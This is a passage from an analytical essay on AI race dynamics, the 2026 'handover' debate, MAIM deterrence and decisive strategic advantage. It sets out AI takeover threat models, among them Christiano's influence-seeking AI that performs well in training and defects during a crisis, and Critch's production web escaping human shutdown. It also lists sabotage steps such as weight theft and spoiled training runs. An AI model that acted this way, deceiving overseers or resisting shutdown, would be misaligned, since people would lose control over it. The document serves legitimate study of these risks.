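The pressure may also grow as AI does more of the research. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that each version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next. If so, a company that pauses for a month loses more than a month of ordinary work, because it also delays the tool that would have sped up later work.

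### Pausing together or stopping alone

People who accept the racing claim disagree about what a careful company should do while the race continues. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would use the time to work on alignment with AI on the brink of superintelligence, and release the result just before a less careful company caught up. He opposes SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that such companies must stop at once even if others carry on.

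The argument for companies stopping together is the same as for merging laboratories, since a company that stops alone falls behind comparable rivals. In the race model, companies that stop together reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this fallback is in practice the same as the plan of people who openly want to dominate. Both groups think powerful AI is dangerous, believe they are the good side, and conclude that they should build it first. The careful companies have reason to accelerate until the last moment, because a longer lead gives them more time to spend on safety.

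The two plans differ at the end, when Alexander's companies would stop and the others would not. But outsiders cannot observe that difference while everyone is still accelerating. They have to trust a promise to stop, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one. Alexander's plan would be more credible if the companies agreed beforehand on what would trigger the pause and let someone else enforce it. The companies would also need a reliable estimate of their lead. If they thought they had six months but had four, a less careful rival would catch up two months before they expected.

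### The production web

A race can end in disaster because somebody builds a dangerous AI in a hurry. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a slower disaster, for which no company or AI system is chiefly to blame. He calls the network of companies at its centre the "production web".

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's money, work and staff and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their jobs.
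2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry automate.
3. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, power and manufacturing trade more and more with one another. Together, they can soon operate without supplies from anyone else.
4. One firm develops software that can do engineering, including work on the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the staff, who retire on generous terms.
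5. Banks are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the payment records that would have told them what the firms were doing.
6. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none. Even company directors cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content.
7. People eventually agree that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, but they now depend on the firms, whose facilities are too well defended to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

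Critch then changes the details, but each version ends the same way. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax these rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. One person may wander off and another may take the lead, but the group still arrives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, writing as tkgilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, says the structure of a market can explain such an outcome better than the choices of any one firm. He would ask whether there are monopolies, who regulates them and whether unions exist. If this is right, aligning or closing one company will not help much, because another will take its place. Critch wants developers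 to give AI systems a strong aversion to pushing people aside, and he wants to reduce the competitive pressure too.

Some steps are much easier to believe than others. Businesses already adopt software because their competitors have it, but the seventh step requires governments to wait until they can stop the firms only through civil war, even though governments start out with armies, courts and the power to tax. Critch attributes the delay to prosperity and competition between countries, but he does not estimate how likely such a delay is.

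### When society stops needing people

Paul Christiano described a similar outcome two years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can count complaints more easily than it can tell whether people are safe. An AI that becomes very good at reducing complaints may do so by hiding crimes and intimidating the people who report them. Officials can choose a better measure, but the system eventually becomes too complicated for them to correct. A country that stops using such AI falls behind economically and militarily.

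Christiano also worries about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would perform well in training because doing so would gain it influence, so training would tend to preserve it. It might behave well for years and then stop during a war or a serious cyberattack, when people could no longer recover from the failure of the systems they relied on.

Much of this could also happen under a single project. Christiano says that if progress is fast enough, the same problems will arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world. Competition makes them worse mainly because anyone who slows down to look for a solution falls behind.

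*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if no AI seeks it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears. For instance, a government that raises most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for political campaigns and media that favour more of it, and the resulting laws increase their profits.

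AI that lets someone stage a coup without soldiers would also let a government ignore strikes and tax boycotts. People would keep the vote only as long as those in power respected it.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

One reply to the production web is that companies have owners. A fully automated company whose AI is aligned with its shareholders can trade in the same network as efficiently as the others. Its shareholders can spend the profits on clean water or anything else, and its AI can warn them if the company is about to do something they would hate. Critch's companies escape control because their real goals came from training and are opaque, so his story already includes a failure of alignment.

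This reply works best if loyalty does not slow a company's growth. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size. One doubles its output every year, while the other grows by 80 per cent a year because it lets people review its largest decisions. After ten years, the first is almost three times as large as the second, and after twenty years, more than eight times. If loyal AI needs no such reviews, the two grow equally fast and competition does not favour the disloyal one.

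Owners of loyal AI also still face ordinary collective action problems. A thousand shareholders might all want clean rivers, but each company would still earn more by polluting. People solve such problems with laws, and AI that gave voters honest advice could help them agree on good ones. But that advice would not give a vote to people outside the country, or income to people who own no shares and can no longer find work.

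Competition can also reward safety where customers can tell which products are safer. Critch acknowledges that companies have sometimes competed to have the highest standards, and that competition works differently across industries. A business will quickly drop an AI that deletes its files, but it has no way to notice that its own automation, together with everyone else's, is slowly reducing voters' influence.

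### The dispute over a "handover"

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began arguing in public about whether people should hand control of society to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the question in an October lecture at Harvard, which he adapted as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own. He imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and invests money better than any human competitor. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a powerful incentive to step back. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, market competition will take control of it away from people. Ball, an executive at a company helping to build the technology, is describing a danger close to the one Critch describes.

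In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says many people in the industry think AI will inevitably sideline humans, though they rarely say so openly and don't all agree that it would be good. He rejects this view, arguing that anyone who held it five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now. That is a fair point about the speed of change, but weak evidence about later stages, because today's companies still need people for much of their work. Ball concedes that he could be wrong, and that many basic liberal principles might have to go if autonomous companies began to outcompete human ones.

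On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Common Dreams reported that he called on the whole industry to leave its default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Earlier that month, Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

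Three days after Wang's post, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also listed Amodei's earlier remarks that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Anthropic answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

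Amodei replied the same day in a long post, and thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* reproduces much of it. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He compared such a handover to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made better decisions than democracy. He distinguished governing a society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thinks more automation will often save lives. He also listed cases in which people might want limits, including AI that builds its successors with too little supervision.

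Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. He cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo, based on personal impression rather than a survey, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted to build AGI, so democratic control over its use comes too late.

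Amodei says clearly that he does not want a handover to AI, but selection can produce one without anyone wanting it. In Critch's story, banks, factories and ministries automate one task after another, each for a sensible reason, and the combined effect is that people lose control, although nobody gave AI the right to govern. Amodei's distinction between giving AI tasks and letting it govern is therefore least useful against the danger that most worries the critics of competition. His remark about autonomous weapons illustrates the pressure they describe, because his reason for letting machines decide is that an enemy might do so first.

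thezvi concludes that the AI companies know people do not want to hand control to AI but have no workable plan to avoid it, and he sees no good alternative except not building superintelligent AI. He describes a proposal by the researcher Boaz Barak to have aligned AI systems monitor the others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. The proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know how to set or enforce one.

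### What people who fear competition would fund

Developers first need a way to slow down together, because in the race model a team puts itself at a disadvantage by being careful alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. They would also favour research methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

Companies that agree on a pace also need a way to measure it. In November, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models and proposed that other companies do the same, so that they could all use the measure to set the pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. With these figures, companies could agree on a limit and notice when somebody breaks it. Without an agreement, each company would only learn how close its rivals were, and in the race model that knowledge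 usually increases the danger when enmity is high.

Shared standards would reduce what a company loses by being careful, since its competitors would have to take the same precautions. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, and calls for transparency, common safety standards and international coordination. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated. Such reports would show whether people still supervise the work, and would do so while the company could still go back.

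None of this would stop selection if every AI were safe but people still became unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people have over the economy, culture and government, so that people can see a decline while they can still reverse it. Governments could also require human approval for certain decisions, such as dismissing judges or using lethal force, and give everyone a share of the income from automation. Amodei told CBS that he could imagine a combination of democratic governments overseeing Anthropic's technology, though he did not commit to handing over the company.

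Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. The bill they introduced in September would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. It would also create a cabinet-level agency, which would need enough power to stop the richest companies in the country. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of Ball's lecture, his remedies included restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. Measures like these would reduce competition by concentrating power. A national rule requiring human approval would concentrate power less, but companies could move to countries without such a rule, as they do in Critch's story.

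## The case for deterrence and agreed limits between states

Companies can escape a national rule by moving abroad, so a fifth group looks to states to restrain one another. Its members propose that states prevent any one of them from reaching superintelligence alone, either by threatening to sabotage rivals that try or by agreeing not to try. The two approaches can support each other, since a state that fears sabotage has more reason to sign an agreement, and a state that admits inspectors gives its rivals less reason to attack.

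### What states would threaten to do

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the Meta executive who later warned against a "handover" to AI. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence endangers other states because the rival may lose control of its AI and harm everyone, or keep control and dictate to every other state. A government that expects either outcome would rather disable the project than wait.

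The threat is mainly against the AI project, not against cities. Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and break into its staff's devices.
2. Insiders or hackers steal the model's weights, secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those data centres or power plants.
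5. The attacker strikes many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They expect a standoff because AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Nothing can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and harder to enlarge, and hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it. A government that understood this would expect to lose its project before finishing it. They object for the same reason to a national superintelligence project in the American desert, which satellites could easily find.

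*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that states need to maintain it. It recommends that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and keep large numbers of chips away from reckless regimes. It also recommends that they agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The standoff is not meant to last for decades. States that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to let rivals inspect their projects, and might eventually share a switch that could turn those projects off.

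### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

A nuclear strike is hard to miss, but satellite images of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to find out, and say that at most companies a secret flaw in Slack or iPhone software would be enough. Oscar Delaney, who reviews the arguments for and against MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that American laboratories probably cannot stop China from spying on them. But China could follow their work closely and still misjudge its consequences. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

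Relying on spies also conflicts with protecting the laboratories. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing and sabotage them without missiles. Aschenbrenner wants them to reach that level. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want to keep model weights away from terrorists, who could exploit some of the same weaknesses as a foreign state. Inspections would be a better way to let rivals monitor the laboratories, if states could agree on them.

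Nuclear deterrence and MAIM also work at different times. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, because some of its submarines will survive. Sabotage has to succeed before the leader finishes its AI, since afterwards its rival may have no way to respond. Suppose the leader is 12 months from superintelligence and its rival is 18 months away. An attack that delays the leader by 4 months still leaves it 2 months ahead, and it will be on guard against another.

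Critics of MAIM say a determined leader could carry on in hardened sites or spread its training across many places. Defenders reply that developers now concentrate their chips in a few large centres, and that moving them would give a rival time to catch up. They add that, even without doing lasting damage, an attacker might make the leader afraid to use its AI for military purposes by planting a hidden flaw in it, or merely claiming to have done so.

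It is also unclear which acts would be forbidden. In nuclear deterrence, the main forbidden act is using the weapon. In MAIM, the most likely candidate is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

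The change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them could be gradual. Delaney points out that a leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. He replies that vague red lines can still deter, as when Russia limits its flights into NATO airspace without knowing exactly what would get an aircraft shot down. He adds that an attacker that begins with small cyberattacks can show where its limits are as it goes. Showing limits this way takes time, however, and if an intelligence explosion takes a few months, the states may not get through many steps of escalation before one side has won.

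### How likely is a standoff, and would it be good?

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

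His figures also imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgements, and the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Still, a standoff that fails this way could be much worse than no standoff. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, and Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who think it most likely.

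Delaney also asks whether a standoff would be desirable. He compares a war, a negotiated slowdown and an American race that China does not stop, and values the last two by multiplying the chance of solving alignment by the value of the world that would follow. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an American-dominated future is worth 1, a future shared with China 0.9 and a nuclear war 0.1. Suppose also that the chance of solving alignment is 40 per cent in a race and 80 per cent after a slowdown. The race is then worth 0.4 and the slowdown 0.72. If MAIM leads to either a slowdown or a war, it is better than the race when the chance of a slowdown is more than about 48 per cent. But if the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment only to 45 per cent, the chance of a slowdown has to be more than 98 per cent.

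### When would a state choose to pause?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium because the dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger it are ones that armed forces want. Other critics object more broadly that a country that stops alone falls behind, just as a company does, so two rival countries will race even if both know that racing may end in catastrophe.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that this is true only under some conditions. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. The result depends on four variables:

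- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the frontrunner is ahead.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).
- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead tells anyone about who will win.

A state that pauses takes full precautions. A state that races gains a boost worth 0.15 in capability, but if it wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. If the two states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

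P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Each state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. Both are 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing.

Take two equally capable states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82 per cent. The formulas then give one state these payoffs:

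| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 12 | 0.50 | −0.78 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. A state that races gets 0.57 instead of 0.50 if its rival pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. Roussel and his co-authors call this world Preemption.

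When C is 12, each state does better by pausing whatever its rival does, so both pause without an agreement. This world is called Safe Harmony. When C is 4, each state does best by pausing if its rival pauses and racing if its rival races, so the outcome depends on whether the two trust each other. This world, called Trust, covers values of C from about 1.6 to 8.9, and it is where treaties and inspections would help most.

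The fourth world, Subversion, can appear when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.3 and C is 2. If both pause, the laggard has less than a 5 per cent chance of winning. If it races while the frontrunner pauses, its chance rises to about 18 per cent and its payoff roughly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.10. The frontrunner still prefers to pause, because it will probably win anyway and its own precautions remove most of the danger.

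A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 and the states are equal, each will pause alongside its rival once C reaches about 0.8, instead of 1.6. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore help bring about a pause before anyone builds it.

In this model, somebody still wins when both states pause, and the payoff of 0.50 is each state's chance of eventually building superintelligence safely. Under a real moratorium, neither state would build it while the ban lasted, so a government unhappy with its present position would gain less from pausing than the table suggests. The model also has only two states and one round of choices, and it leaves out secret cheating.

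What leaders believe about C matters a great deal. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, which has been much less worried. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to look for independent evidence about how leaders see the risk, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

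### Three dangers of a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the United States and China would both be safer without a race. One danger is losing, since at most one country can win. American talk of beating China could also persuade a country that has not yet joined the race to do so.

Another danger is war. Governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI, so two countries might each believe they would win. Either might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had disabled some of its systems. A country that feared its nuclear weapons would soon be useless might fire them early or let machines make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Competition over AI would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced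 chips.

Rendall and his co-authors are more doubtful than supporters of MAIM that a state would deliberately attack a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear-armed country will hesitate to strike another over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take a similar risk if they could see an intelligence explosion happening. Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence will be less likely to start a preventive war, but they will also have little reason to agree to a pause.

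The third danger is losing control of AI. As with companies, racing leaves less time for alignment, and rivalry between states also makes safety research harder to share. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a risk of more than 10 per cent if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who would not accept more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

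How urgent this is depends partly on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think it probably is not, at least in public. They attribute much of the talk of a Chinese race to American technology companies, and point out that the United States has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling chips to China. On the other side, the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, although one company's plan is not national policy. The American limits also became stricter again in November.

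### What a halt would have to specify

Proposed halts differ in what they would stop and what would end them. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. It is easy to check when a fixed period has ended, but it may end before the safety problem is solved. The 2025 condition avoids this but leaves open who would decide that scientists agree.

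A treaty would also have to say how each side could catch the other cheating. Hendrycks and his co-authors call a moratorium without inspections toothless for this reason. Several tools they propose for keeping chips from terrorists could also help enforce a halt. Exporters could record where every advanced chip goes, and cameras that reveal tampering could confirm that it stays there. Chips could be designed to report their approximate location and to require permission before joining a large group. Inspectors could protect a site's secrets by using AI to examine its code and report only whether the site was following the rules.

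Counting chips becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer chips to do the same work. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves every year. After five years, inspectors would have to find sites with only 3,125 chips. Rendall and his co-authors expect that superintelligence will eventually be possible on widely available hardware, so a halt might gain years for alignment research but probably could not last forever.

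### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

States would have less reason to attack or race if they believed the winner would leave them alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince them of this to make a preventive war less likely, since even a war the United States won could be extremely damaging. Other countries most fear what the paper calls "trampling", in which the United States uses overwhelming AI to threaten their survival.

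The promise is hard to rely on because a government makes it while it still needs other countries, but would have to keep it when it no longer does. Its leaders may also change, or the same leaders may want more once they can have it. This problem is most severe in Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs, because the United States would make that promise when it was already certain to win.

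Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100 and would lose only 20 in reputation by breaking a public promise. It will break the promise. Spending 20 on a friendly gesture beforehand proves little, because the money is gone whatever the government does later, and an aggressive government would gladly spend 20 to avoid being attacked before it was ready to dominate. A deposit of 120 that it would forfeit by breaking its word would lead it to keep the promise, because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

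Patell and Guest suggest that such a deposit could consist of AI chips. The United States would keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But AI might make the United States so rich that losing the chips would matter little, or so powerful that it could take them back by force. The deposit would also be too small if domination turned out to be worth much more than expected.

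Some weaker measures are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. The Pentagon could stop hiding AI weapons programmes from most of Congress, and Congress could require a president to consult it before a first strike. Lawmakers would have to draft such a law carefully, because an attack by AI might involve no soldiers and end within a day. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

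The most convincing measure would be to make trampling impossible, for example by building only AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody can yet make an AI refuse reliably, and anyone with its weights can cheaply remove the refusal. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret AI without the restriction, and each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without it. This last requirement would make the systems' goals very hard to change, which would be dangerous if the goals were wrong.

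Partial reassurance could prevent a war. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then trample others. The rival's overall estimate of being trampled is 21 per cent. If it would attack at anything above 20 per cent, measures that cut its estimate of the United States trampling others from 70 to 50 per cent would lower the overall estimate to 15 per cent and prevent the attack. Patell and Guest therefore think several weak measures together might be enough, as long as the rival is uncertain about the technology as well as American intentions.

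### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Washington in September. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing did not immediately comment, CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported. The next day, both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

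The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but a Chinese statement in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* said only that China respected the American wording. Trump's accounts of China's wishes conflict. Before the summit, he wrote that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead.

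In a MAIM standoff, an incident channel could let a government ask its rival about a suspected incident before retaliating. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a government might mistake a software fault for sabotage. But the White House announcement did not define "incident", and neither government has said publicly what kind of AI project it would sabotage.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said more narrowly that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.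 Without a text, it is unclear which version the leaders accepted, what counts as a major operation, or whether approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as involvement.

Even the broader version would not limit how powerful an AI either country could build. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. On 16 November, four days before his interview, the Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

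## Can one project get far enough ahead?

Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. A lead of a few months gives a company little more than a better product to sell, and a decisive strategic advantage would take much more. The leader might gain one if its AI improved itself so quickly that the gap became enormous within months, or if it used a modest gap to gather wealth, build new weapons or hold its rivals back.

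### An intelligence explosion inside one project

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI would only have to do the work of AI researchers to start an intelligence explosion. Researchers do that work on computers, so the explosion would not require better robots or biology laboratories.

AI that finds better training methods can produce better AI, which then looks for still better methods. This cycle speeds up only if the AI's research ability improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes four months. If each doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 18 months, compared with 40 months at a steady pace. If each doubling takes 25 per cent longer than the one before, ten doublings take about 11 years.

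In a 2025 report in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think the evidence on past improvements in algorithms suggests that progress could speed up in this way without more chips. They identify two obstacles: training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often requires a lot of computing power. They think AI developers could find ways around both.

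An intelligence explosion could also depend on hardware. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, considers AI that improves software, designs better chips or builds more of them. An explosion driven by software favours a single winner most, because one company could develop the software in secret on chips it already owns. A company that needed new chip factories would still depend on suppliers in several countries.

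### Using a modest lead to gain a larger one

A leader could try to outgrow everyone else economically. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines this with a simple model in which larger economies grow faster. The United States produces about 25 per cent of the world's output. If every country received advanced AI at the same time, the other countries could trade with one another as a bloc three times as large, which would outgrow the United States.

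The result changes if the United States has the AI to itself. Suppose its economy doubles every year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. After two years, its share of world output rises from 25 to about 56 per cent. A head start of three months would make much less difference. In RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma describes a disagreement about whether a lead would last. Some people expect rivals to invest and imitate until the leader's advantage disappears, as they did with earlier technologies. Others think AGI might let the leader make its advantage permanent.

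Weapons could bring power faster than economic growth. In a podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could use its lead in rockets to lock other countries out of space. SpaceX's Starship could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and interceptors in orbit might one day stop enough missiles to undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could jam or hack the satellites, or attack the launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it.

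A leader could also slow its rivals by breaking into their computers, buying the chips they need or lobbying for rules that keep them out. It is unclear how much a short lead would allow. The policy analyst Anton Leicht told Tom Reed that, with today's cyber capabilities alone, being two to six months ahead would have a "somewhat limited" effect, though he expected later models to make such a lead more valuable.

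### Kokotajlo's argument about slow progress, and his correction

Gradual progress might seem to rule out a single winner, because rivals would have time to copy each advance. In August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI developed over several years. He imagined a change like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. His argument, as he restated it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, went roughly as follows:

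1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world in technology could probably have conquered it.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies.
4. An AI company might keep its lead for a few years, because it only has to guard the secrets of one organisation. An industrial power would have had to guard the secrets of its whole economy for decades.

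In the review, Kokotajlo withdrew the fourth step and wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that only the leader has and the time its rivals would need to catch up. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times faster, rivals can match the same stock of secret ideas in a tenth of the time.

He compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides 90 per cent of the acceleration for both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks. The wind represents discoveries that every project can use. A project that contributes only a small part of the world's progress will therefore find it hard to stay years ahead while everyone speeds up.

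An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every four months and the leader is three months ahead. Three months is three-quarters of a doubling, so the leader is about 1.7 times as capable as its nearest rival. The leader's AI then makes its research ten times faster, and its capability starts to double every 12 days. The size of the gap now depends on when the rival speeds up by the same amount:

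| When the rival speeds up | Leader's advantage from then on | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 1.7 times | 9 days |
| 1 month later | 8 times | 5 weeks |
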